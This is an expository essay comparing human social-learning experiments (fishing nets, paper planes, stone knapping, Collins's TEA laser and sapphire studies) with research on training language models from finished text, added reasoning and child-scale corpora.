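Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012), in *Social Learners Require Process Information to Outperform Individual Learners*, asked 120 adults to build virtual fishing nets. They played in groups of five for 15 rounds. In each round, a player had three minutes to choose a square grid of attachment points, stretch ropes of three thicknesses between them and tie knots. The program then released 500 fish. Larger nets met more fish. Thick ropes made a net easier for fish to see, small fish escaped through wide meshes, and fishing stopped if the net broke. Players' scores depended on the number and size of the fish they caught, but nobody told them how a net's design affected their score.

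Two of the hidden rules were about order:

1. If two ropes crossed at an attaching point, the player had to knot them together before adding another rope.
2. If the ropes differed in thickness, the player had to place the thickest first and the thinnest last.

Breaking either rule lowered the expected catch, but the finished net looked the same. Suppose two players build identical nets from a thick red rope and a thin green one. The player who places the red rope first will catch more fish on average, and nobody could tell why by comparing the nets. Psychologists call a product opaque when a learner cannot work out from it how to make an equally good one.

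Between rounds, all players saw the scores of the others in their group. Eight groups saw only the scores. In another eight, players could also click on a score to see a picture of the net, and in the last eight they could replay its construction step by step. Players could not talk to each other.

Players who could replay the steps had significantly higher total scores than those who saw only scores (P < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand experiments). They also scored significantly higher than those who saw pictures (P = 0.03). Seeing pictures gave no significant advantage over learning alone (P = 0.16), though with only eight groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

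The replays seem to have helped weaker players catch up more than they helped anyone build an exceptional net. The highest score in each group did not differ significantly between conditions. Copying also made the nets more alike, even between groups that had no contact, but the shape they converged on was not the best one available. This convergence was strongest among players who saw the steps.

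Derex and colleagues designed the order rules so that a picture would not be enough. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a finished object doesn't show something important about how it was made, but not how often this is true of real objects. The replays were also recordings, so the players learned from a demonstrator who never responded to them, like the Google DeepMind agents that followed a recorded expert. The players also had 15 attempts of their own to help them learn.

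### Paper planes, baskets and towers

In an earlier experiment, seeing only finished products was enough for designs to improve. Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, divided 700 people into 70 chains and asked them to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. In such chains, a few people take part at a time, and a newcomer regularly replaces whoever has been there longest (*Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, 2010). Some participants could watch others fold, some could only inspect finished planes, and some received spoken instruction. *End State Copying by Humans (Homo sapiens)* (Caldwell, Schillinger and colleagues, 2012) reports that any one of these was enough for the planes to improve along the chain, but adds that more complex or less familiar tasks might give a different result.

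Derex and colleagues explain the difference partly by the plane's creases, which show where to fold and at what angle. They also point out that almost every Western child has made a paper plane, so the participants could fill any gaps from memory. If this is right, whether a product is opaque depends on the observer's experience, and someone who had never folded paper might learn much less from the same plane.

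Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, used a less familiar task. Participants had five minutes to make a basket that would carry as much rice as possible, using any of 13 materials. Along chains of six people, the baskets improved by about the same amount whether participants watched the building, got advice, or saw only earlier baskets and learned how much rice each had carried. Advice did make the baskets sturdier, with only one of 50 breaking, compared with 10 when participants watched and 14 when they inspected finished baskets.

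People who worked alone improved about as much over six baskets as the chains did. But each person in a chain made only one basket, so inspecting a finished basket may have been a fair substitute for practice.

It matters whether the learner knows how good the product is. In *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task* (2014), groups built weight-bearing devices from reeds and clay. Watching others build led to improvement, but seeing finished devices did not. Zwirner and Thornton note, however, that the people who saw finished devices didn't know how well those devices had worked. The pretraining loss doesn't indicate which texts are good either, though a review or complaint elsewhere in the corpus may.

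Young children can learn from finished objects too. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017) asked children aged four to six to build something as tall as possible from sticks and plasticine. The towers averaged 17.8 cm among children who saw no example, 28.1 cm among those who watched an adult build a tall tripod, and 28.6 cm among those who saw only the finished tripod. Few children in either of the last two groups copied the tripod itself, so most seem to have taken a more general idea from it, such as putting one stick on top of another.

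### Five ways to pass on stone knapping

Stone tools are harder to copy. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015), 184 adults learned to strike sharp flakes from a lump of flint with a hammerstone, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. The adults learned in chains, with a trained experimenter teaching the first pupil in each. Each pupil had five minutes to learn, made as many good flakes as possible, and then taught the next pupil. All pupils had their own flint and hammerstone to practise with, but each received one of five kinds of help.

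| Help for the pupil | Chance of a usable flake per strike | Share of flakes that were usable |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Watching the tutor, without interaction | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| A tutor who could also slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the pupil's grip | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| The same, with gestures | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| The same, with gestures and speech | 0.10 | 0.73 |

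At these rates, which are estimates for the first pupil in a chain, a pupil who had studied finished flakes would need about 33 strikes to get a usable one, a pupil who had watched would need 25, and a pupil whose tutor could speak would need 10. Teaching improved pupils' performance, but on all six of the researchers' measures there was little evidence that watching was better than studying the flakes.

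With the fishing nets, by contrast, seeing the steps helped a lot. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the strike is too fast for an observer to see important details, such as the exact point of impact and the angle of the edge. Watching the process, like examining the finished object, can therefore fail to show how the object was made. In the net game, every step was a rope or a knot that appeared on the screen, so the replay left nothing out. A tutor working with flint can point to the right spot, and one who can speak can also name the angle.

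The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the tutor's responses. It had no yoked control, and some of the tutor's help, such as a slow strike shown from a good angle with commentary, could also be given on film. The tutors' incentives also differed. Those who could teach earned more if their pupils did well, while those whom pupils could only watch earned more for their own flakes.

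Speech helped these pupils, but they could also see and handle the stone while the tutor talked. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) found that pupils taught only by speech did worse than those taught by gestures alone or by gestures with speech. This suggests that text is a poor way to learn a manual skill.

The benefits of teaching faded quickly, and by the fifth person in a chain, the chance of producing a usable flake was similar in all conditions. Tutors soon stopped passing on accurate information about the angle of the edge, although advice about where to strike lasted longer.

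Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that five minutes is unrealistically short, since real knapping apprenticeships last for years. They cannot rule out that all five groups would have become equally skilled with more time, although they suspect the gaps would have widened first.

A later experiment suggests that people can work out some knapping techniques without help. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested 28 adults one at a time, giving each a glass hemisphere, a cobble and a granite block. Participants had up to four hours to get a reward from a box, which they could do by cutting a rope. All 25 participants who knew no knapping technique began to use one, and 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it without prompting. Participants took 36 minutes on average to produce their first sharp edge.

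Snyder and colleagues conclude that the teaching in earlier studies may only have made people learn faster. The glass they used was easy to knap, and their participants remained beginners. Still, people with the right materials worked out how to make flakes on their own, by hitting things and seeing what broke. They couldn't have learned the method just by looking at a finished flake.

### Which texts are like the plane?

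These results mostly make sense if success depends on how much a finished product reveals about how it was made. *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, a study of toolmaking by New Caledonian crows, makes the same distinction, noting that people could improve paper planes and baskets from finished products alone, but not stone tools.

Some texts are like the plane, because the finished object shows its own form. A sonnet's metre, rhyme scheme and length are all on the page, so a model can learn the form without seeing any poet's drafts. A knitting pattern is more like the replay of a net, because it lists the steps for making something.

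Other texts, like a picture of the net, show a result without showing how it was made. Anyone can check the line "8,051 = 83 × 97" by multiplying, but it doesn't show a model how to find those factors or the factors of another number. A fuller text might point out that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Likewise, a contract contains the agreed terms but not the offers each side rejected, and scientific papers leave out much of what happened in the laboratory.

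*CoT Information* (2025) compares learning from questions and answers alone with learning that also includes the intermediate steps, or "chain of thought". It notes that without the steps, learning a complex procedure with many steps can require an impractical amount of data. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that when the learner sees every step, the difficulty of learning the whole procedure depends on the same quantity as the difficulty of learning a single next step. The proof assumes that the steps follow a fixed rule and that this rule is among those the learner can consider. Ordinary text rarely meets these conditions because few writers record every step.

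Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) trained one model on written records of searches for a solution, including mistakes and dead ends, and another on only the best steps. The model that had seen the mistakes was substantially better at solving problems.

But *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes a model trained on direct solutions that did better than one trained on search records. The direct-solution model solved most test problems in fewer than ten attempts. The search-trained model closely copied the search procedure in its training data, including needless exploration of wrong paths. A model that learns from a process may also learn its faults, like the players who converged on a mediocre net.

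Developers can also invent a process when nobody recorded one. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) turned finished programs into series of edits that could have produced them. Models trained on the edits wrote more varied code than models trained on the original programs, and its quality was equal or better. Training on reconstructed reasoning applies a similar idea to other kinds of text.

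A model may not need every text to include the steps, because it could learn them from other texts. Adults who had made paper planes before could probably work out the folds from a finished one, and a model that has read many worked factorisations may be able to fill in the steps behind an answer given without working. This works only if enough people have written down the steps, which is more likely for algebra than for knapping.

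Text can also pass on rules of thumb, which are neither finished products nor complete sets of steps. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Perez and Derex (2026) gave 400 adults ten tries each to assign eight guests to eight rooms without knowing the guests' preferences. Some received an earlier participant's final arrangement, and others received only a rule from that participant, in the form "X and Y must be neighbours".

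People who got an arrangement averaged 6,081 points in total and those who got a rule averaged 5,959, compared with 5,156 for those who started from nothing. By the last try, there was no reliable difference between the two groups that got help. But the people who got a rule tried more arrangements, and the share of correct rules rose from one generation to the next when participants passed on rules, but not when they passed on arrangements. Perez and Derex argue that a finished solution leaves out what its maker learned about the problem, and that a rule can preserve some of it.

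One of the real rules cited is that a kayak should be about three times as long as the kayaker is tall. That would have helped the Polar Inuit choose a length, but they would still have had to work out how to build the boat.

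## Building a laser from papers and training a model on finished text

A scientific paper should contain enough for another scientist to repeat the work, so a technique should be easier to learn from a paper than from a kayak or a picture of a fishing net. The sociologist Harry Collins looked into this in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser.

### Seven laboratories and a published design

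The transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser, uses an electric discharge to put energy into carbon dioxide gas. Higher pressure gives more power, but it also makes the current form an arc instead of spreading evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up and sending them across the beam instead of along it. The laboratory kept the device secret for two years, then announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

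In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Most of the physicists had first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A fuller article followed in June 1970, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited it. There were also unpublished drafts and internal reports. Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded.

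The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins traced twelve of these links, four of which involved people moving for a long stay. Within Britain, the main source of help was a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon. Even after a visit, a laboratory's laser often didn't work, and more visits and phone calls followed. Physicists also told Collins about two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

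Collins acknowledges that this case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the technique was new and even the experts did not understand it. One had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Collins also allows that somebody could have reinvented the laser without help, since Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. But he looked for laboratories that had worked in isolation, by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and checking grant applications and citations, and found none.

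### Lard, silk and sapphire

A later case shows what personal contact can add. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow closed the gap.

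To measure Q, a physicist hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the result too low. In 1998 the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the group tried twenty ways of hanging it without getting above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week and some 90 hours in the laboratory they measured more than 100 million.

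The Glasgow group had trusted the Moscow results since their first visit, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. Without that trust they might have given up. They also learned patience from Checkhov, who would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a low reading.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

The scientists who wrote the papers deliberately left out some of the information they could have shared. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Another physicist claimed always to have told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The laboratories were competing, and a visitor who did not know what to ask could learn very little.

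Authors also omit things because it does not occur to them that a reader could go wrong. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes how people who had seen a working TEA laser built a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which was correct but did not show distances, naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The connecting lead was then too long for the laser to work.

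Sometimes the expert does not know which details matter either. One laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone then thought insignificant, and a visitor from the Canadian laboratory was the one who noticed. In Glasgow, Checkhov greased the silk thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow physicists copied him, they found by trial and error that some people's grease worked reliably, others' worked only occasionally, and some people's skin was too dry.

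People also learn some things only by handling the material. The crystal needs a thin band of grease where the thread touches it. Too much makes it wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. After getting a slightly low reading, a Glasgow physicist told Collins that there probably hadn't been enough grease, and that he could "sort of tell" by looking.

### Could somebody have written it down?

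Much of this could go into a paper, and some of it later did. Once people know that the lead's length matters, they can write "keep the lead short". By 1974 a journal had published unusually detailed instructions for building a TEA laser, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow them first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. Firms were also starting to sell the laser ready-made, which removed the need for most of the skill.

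Readers may miss the importance of a detail even when it is written down. The Moscow team's book, published in English in 1985, mentioned that a fatty film such as pork fat was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also showed a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins thinks a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic. Before Checkhov came, the Glasgow group was using a different grease, steel piano wire and a much longer suspension. As an easy improvement, Collins suggests that authors report how many attempts a result took and how many it still takes. Contact with the Moscow team was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999.

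Collins uses the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people have not put into words or cannot. His most extreme example is the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's own language, which he thought people could pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious copying. In *The TEA Set* he argued similarly that nobody could list all the rules for using the letter x in algebra, and that a list of every past use would not tell a student how to use it next.

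Language models are evidence against this part of the argument. They write grammatical sentences and use x correctly in new equations, and they learned to do so largely from past uses. They could learn this from a corpus because every sentence in it is an example of somebody forming a sentence, while a physical skill such as greasing thread is only described there. Taber (2013), a review of Collins's later book, reports his argument that some tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society and not to individuals, and that this explains how people can do things that machines can't. But a society's writing shows much of its knowledge of how to use words.

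### An answer and its steps

Mathematics is also mostly written down, but authors leave out steps. Suppose a text contains only "47 × 38 = 1786". Training makes the model more likely to write 1786 after "47 × 38 =", which it could do by memorising the answer. There are 8,100 such products of two two-digit numbers, and a model that memorised them would need to see nearly all of them. If the text instead reads "47 × 40 = 1880, less 94, is 1786", each step is easier and can be reused in other problems. For example, subtracting 47 from 1880 gives 47 × 39.

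The steps also make the answer easier to predict. If a model can only narrow the answer to four-digit numbers ending in 6, there are 900 candidates. If it gives each the same probability and the answer is a single token, the penalty is ln 900, or 6.80. After reading "1880, less 94", the model only has to subtract. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. Several research groups have used this idea to restore reasoning that authors left out.

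### Adding the thoughts behind a text

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini pairs of consecutive passages and asked it to write the background knowledge and reasoning that led from one to the next. They then trained a much smaller model on mathematical web pages with these thoughts added. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. A model that reread the same pages without the thoughts solved 5.7%, and one given the same amount of training on fresh pages solved 11.2%.

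The small model may have just learned mathematics from GPT-4o-mini. To test this, Ruan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages with detailed reasoning included, and a model trained on the paraphrases solved 19.4%. So much of the gain probably came from learning from a capable model, but not all of it. In another experiment, the small model learned from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts on a limited amount of text and then wrote its own. It wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage, and the selection favoured those that were simple and made the passage more predictable. Its MATH score rose over three rounds of retraining on its own thoughts.

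Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, used a simpler method on a larger scale. They prompted an existing model to simulate an expert thinking through each document, then added the result to the end of the document. Text placed there cannot help the new model predict the document, so it is more like a reader's commentary than the author's missing steps. They trained two models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with commentary and one without. The model with commentary did far better at mathematics, even though the other was trained on about three times as many documents. In a separate comparison, commentary from a smaller model worked better than commentary from a larger one on six of eight tests.

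### Rewarding thoughts that predict the text

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out its own reasoning before predicting what comes next in a text. The model got a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the text and 0 if it didn't. After this training, it predicted hard tokens in mathematical solutions slightly better than the original model did without thinking first. This is the fairer comparison because the original model got only 1.4% of the hard tokens right when it did think first.

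That model had already learned to reason from a stronger one, and Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, object that this makes it unclear whether the method would help a model that hadn't. They started with models straight from pretraining and used a more informative reward:

reward = ln p(next token, with the thought) − ln p(next token, without it)

The second probability comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model. In the multiplication example, the thought "1880, less 94" would get a reward of about 6.7. A thought that made the right answer less likely would get a negative one.

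Their small model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0 with the new method, but only to 30.9 with ordinary training on the same text. Nearly all of the difference was in science. Part of that gap arose because ordinary training lowered the science average, but the new method also raised it five points above where the model started.

In both methods, the model tries out thoughts and learns which ones work. This makes them closer than ordinary pretraining to Patel's idea of imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon.

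### Successors in 2026

Finished software also doesn't show how people made it. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model simulate how a team might have written each of about 300,000 code projects by planning the project, deciding which file to write first, and reading earlier files before writing new ones. They then replaced the simulated code with the real code, so only the planning and reasoning were invented. Training on these histories gave modest and uneven gains over training on the finished code. When they refined the reasoning to make the code more predictable, the score on one set of school mathematics problems fell by a point.

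Que, Shi and colleagues (2026) add notes more selectively in *REER-PT*. Their program finds sentences that are hard to predict, and a model checks whether a reader could infer them from what comes before. If so, the model writes a note explaining the connection without giving away the sentence. The program tries rewordings and keeps a note only if it makes the following text easier to predict. Models trained with the notes did slightly better on all eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning, but worse on all three tests of programming. The notes had interrupted the code in the training data, and these models seem to have learned to mix explanations into their programs.

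| Study | Comparison | Test | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Same amount of training on fresh text | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 11.2% | 25.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same number of tokens, no commentary | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.2% | 50.1% |
| Dong and colleagues | Original model, predicting without thinking | Hard tokens in solutions | 20.4% | 23.8% |
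| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Ordinary training on the same text | Average over mathematics and science | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Finished code | Short programs (HumanEval) | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Que and colleagues | Same text without notes | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 53.0% | 55.1% |

The sizes of the gains can't be compared because the models, tests and amounts of training differ, but all six results suggest that ordinary text leaves out something a model can use. They are weaker evidence that the added thoughts resemble what the writers of the original text were thinking, which none of the studies needed to show.

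### Steps that people did record

Ordinary corpora contain some records of work in progress as well as finished text. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, and code-hosting sites keep the changes that programmers made, often with a line explaining why. On a forum, someone may post a wrong solution and get the reply "you dropped a minus sign in the third line", which preserves both the mistake and the correction. A lecture transcript records the order in which a teacher explained something, although a phrase like "this term here" means little without the blackboard. How much of this reaches a model depends on what developers collect, such as whether they include earlier versions of articles or only the latest.

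The experiments rely on such records. Dong and colleagues trained on 4,428 competition problems with solutions from a mathematics wiki and forum, so people had already written out many of the steps. Wang and colleagues also trained existing models further on text with added commentary, which helped Meta's LLaMA models more than Alibaba's Qwen models. They think this is because LLaMA's original corpus contained less reasoning-heavy text. If so, reconstructed thoughts partly substitute for text in which people show their work.

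Laboratories also keep notebooks. The Glasgow notebooks had entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease", and a Moscow notebook revealed the mistake about the crystal. A model trained on thousands of such notebooks would learn much that the published papers omit, but few laboratories publish them.

### Which gaps can a reader fill?

Que and colleagues point out that text can be hard to predict for different reasons. The author may have skipped a step that a reader can fill in, or introduced a name, date or outside fact that a reader couldn't work out by reasoning. The steps behind 47 × 38 are easy to fill in. The writer may have taken 50 × 38 and subtracted 114, but a reader doesn't need to recover those exact steps, because any correct route gives 1786 and the reader can check it.

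Gaps in a laboratory report are harder to fill because a reasonable guess can be wrong. One version of the TEA laser needed specially curved electrodes. The laboratory that supplied the design gave visitors the equations for the curve and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A model asked to write the thoughts behind those equations would probably also say that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to others. Another had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

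Methods that reward a thought for making the text more predictable would not catch this error. If most authors believe that precision is necessary, a thought that agrees with them will predict their next sentence well. To discover the error, somebody had to put a banister rail in a laser and switch it on, but that person did not have to be the learner. Now that Collins has described the result, a model can learn it from his article. The right amount of lard is harder to learn from text. Collins describes both methods of greasing the thread in detail, but a physicist who has read about them still has to hang up a crystal and see how long it rings to tell whether the amount is right.

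## Language models trained on the words a child hears

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model trains on. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, estimate that children hear roughly 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while many current models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. Those models therefore get at least 10,000 times as many words as a child, and perhaps a million times as many.

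*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extends the estimate to age 13, by which time a child has heard between 100 million and 1 billion words. It puts the training data of DeepSeek-V3 at around 10 trillion words, 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. According to *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The age-13 estimate implies 7.7 million to 77 million words a year, or between 0.7 trillion and 7 trillion words over 92,000 years, so the two comparisons roughly agree.

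Children also differ greatly in how many words people say to them. At the daily rates of two toddlers in Weisleder and Fernald's study, people would say about 22 million words to one child over five years and 1.2 million to the other, not counting speech the children overheard.

The comparison makes models look somewhat worse than they are, because a large model learns far more than a child does. Its corpus covers law, chemistry and many languages, and nobody knows how much of that text a model would need to learn English alone.

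### Why children might need less

Caroline Rowland thinks the way children learn matters, not the amount of information they receive. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constructivist framework in which children build their language system from what they hear as their other abilities develop. A child can see, hear and touch a toy at the same time, which helps them work out what the words they hear are about. Children also seek out experience, whereas a model in pretraining cannot choose its documents. They crawl towards a new toy, put it in their mouths or point at it, and each new skill gives them new things to learn from.

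*Constructing language* lists active learning and a multimodal environment among its keywords, but also a "language-ready brain". Rowland and colleagues offer a framework for building theories and do not measure how much each factor contributes, so the data gap between children and language models is not enough to show that a learner needs people who respond.

Researchers can train a language model on the words a child hears to test how much can be learned from those words alone. They can't run the same test on a child, who would have to be raised without senses or company.

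### Is speech to children better training data?

Adults talk to young children in short, repetitive sentences about familiar things. If this speech is unusually good teaching material, a model should learn more from it than from the same amount of other text.

Most experiments train small models from scratch on transcripts from CHILDES, an archive of conversations between children and adults. The usual models are GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. A typical grammar test has pairs of sentences such as "the boy walks" and "the boys walks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

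*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 result that looked very promising. Huebner and colleagues trained a small model on 5 million words of speech to children. On Zorro, a grammar test with a simple vocabulary, it did about as well as a much larger model trained on 30 billion words. This suggests that a model needs only a small part of a modern corpus to pass a simple grammar test, but not that this part has to be speech to children.

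Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared models trained on five collections of about 29 million words each. One collection contained fictional conversations with children, written by GPT-4. Another was a sample from the BabyLM corpus, a mixture of speech, children's books, Wikipedia and other sources. They tested the models' grammar and how closely the models' internal representations of words matched people's ratings of how similar the words are, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

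| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Invented conversations | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

Real speech to children gave no general advantage, and it was the worst of the five training datasets for learning which words are similar. GPT-2 also had one advantage over a child, because it went through its text up to 20 times.

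Children hear simpler speech first and more complex speech later, which might help them learn. When Feng and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the CHILDES conversations from the youngest children to the oldest, it scored 75.6% on grammar, compared with 77.6% with the oldest children first and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the lines within each conversation, however, lowered GPT-2's score from 78.3% to 77.3% and RoBERTa's from 58.4% to 56.0%. So the models may learn a little from the order of remarks in a conversation, even though they don't take part in it.

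Feng and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis that children have a more efficient learning algorithm rather than better data. The experiment supports only part of this. It shows that training GPT-2 on the text of the words children hear does not make it learn like a child. But a child's data also include what the child sees and touches while hearing the words, and the experiment did not vary these.

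Padovani and colleagues got a less favourable result for speech to children in three languages. They compared training on CHILDES with training on equal amounts of Wikipedia, using 4.3 million words of English, 2.3 million of French and 3.8 million of German. GPT-2 scored 76% on Zorro after training on English CHILDES and 69% after training on English Wikipedia, partly because about 40% of the English CHILDES utterances are questions and Zorro tests several constructions that involve questions. On an existing test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, training on Wikipedia gave better results in all three languages.

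A model might fail such a test simply because it has seldom seen the words in it. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new test sentences using both common and rare words from each corpus. Wikipedia still won, even with words chosen to reflect how often they occur in CHILDES:

| Language | Trained on CHILDES | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63% | 72% |
| French | 78% | 86% |
| German | 73% | 83% |

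They suspect repetition is the cause. A model trained repeatedly on the same phrases can do well by memorising them, while a model trained on more varied sentences has to learn a rule that covers them all. English sentences averaged 6 words in CHILDES and 25 in Wikipedia.

Speech to children may still help with other parts of language, such as the meanings of verbs. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, 2026) removed information about sentence structure from the training text and tested how well models learned verbs without it. Models trained on speech to children did better than models trained on writing, but so did models trained on speech between adults. The advantage may therefore come from spoken language in general.

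### One family's conversations

CHILDES combines many studies of different families, so no child hears all of it. The BabyView project comes closer to one child's experience by recording video at home from the child's point of view. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. The transcripts totaled 2.8 million tokens, of which about 725,000 came from the family with the most data.

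| Test | GPT-2, one family (average) | GPT-2, all families |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Zorro) | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Word similarity | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Which properties things inherit from their category | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Everyday world knowledge | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Guessing would score 50% on all of these except word similarity. The models learned some grammar from the transcripts but nothing measurable about the world, even though the researchers had removed test items with words that were absent from the families' speech. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home is too narrow and that books or experience outside the home may supply the rest. Another likely reason is that families seldom describe what everyone in the room can see, so a toddler learns what happens to a dropped cup by watching it.

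Scores on all four tests improved when the researchers trained models on more invented conversation, up to 200 million words. Evidently, models can learn some world knowledge from conversation, but they need a large amount of it.

How much a learner gets from the same words can also depend on its design. After training on data from the same 20 families, the larger version of GPT-2 scored 67.1% on grammar, while a version about a third of its size scored 62.7%.

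The researchers also checked whether the models could help explain the order in which children learn words. They measured how well each model predicted words on a standard vocabulary checklist and compared the results with the ages at which BabyView children began to say those words. The models' predictions explained those ages no better than a count of how often each word occurs.

Feng and Frank later used a larger release of the same recordings, with 4.67 million words. They trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes and tested every model on new speech from every home. Models predicted speech from their own home better than models from other homes did, by 0.77 bits per word. On average, they gave each word about 1.7 times the probability that the other models gave it.

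Most of this advantage had little to do with grammar. About 95% of it came from words that were not in a model's training data. These made up only 6% of the words tested and probably included names and household terms. A much simpler program, which counts short sequences of words and predicts each word from the four before it, produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes. With the standard training method, GPT-2 needed 800,000 to 1.6 million words before it predicted the speech better than this program.

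Drawing the 100,000 words from more homes made the models better at predicting speech from all the homes together, but did not clearly improve their grammar. Which home the words came from also made little difference to grammar. If GPT-2 learns less than a child does, differences in how well families' speech teaches grammar do not seem to be the reason.

Feng and Frank's results are in one respect more favorable to real speech than those of the 2024 experiment. With 800,000 to 3.2 million words of training data, GPT-2 scored about 4.5 points higher on Zorro when trained on BabyView than on invented conversations with a two-year-old. The invented conversations were often better for word similarity, so neither source was better overall.

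Even the full set of transcripts is much smaller than what a child hears in the first few years, which can reach tens of millions of words. A model that fails after 4.67 million words has therefore had less opportunity to learn than a child. CHILDES is closer in size to what a child hears, but a model trained on it learns from thousands of conversations with many different children.

### The BabyLM challenge

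Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have competed to train the best language model on about as many words as a child might hear, usually 10 million or 100 million. The challenge fixes the amount of text and lets entrants change the model and how it is trained. Mayer Martins and colleagues report that in the first two rounds the most promising gains came from changes to the models' design and training objective. This supports the view that current models learn less from their text than they could.

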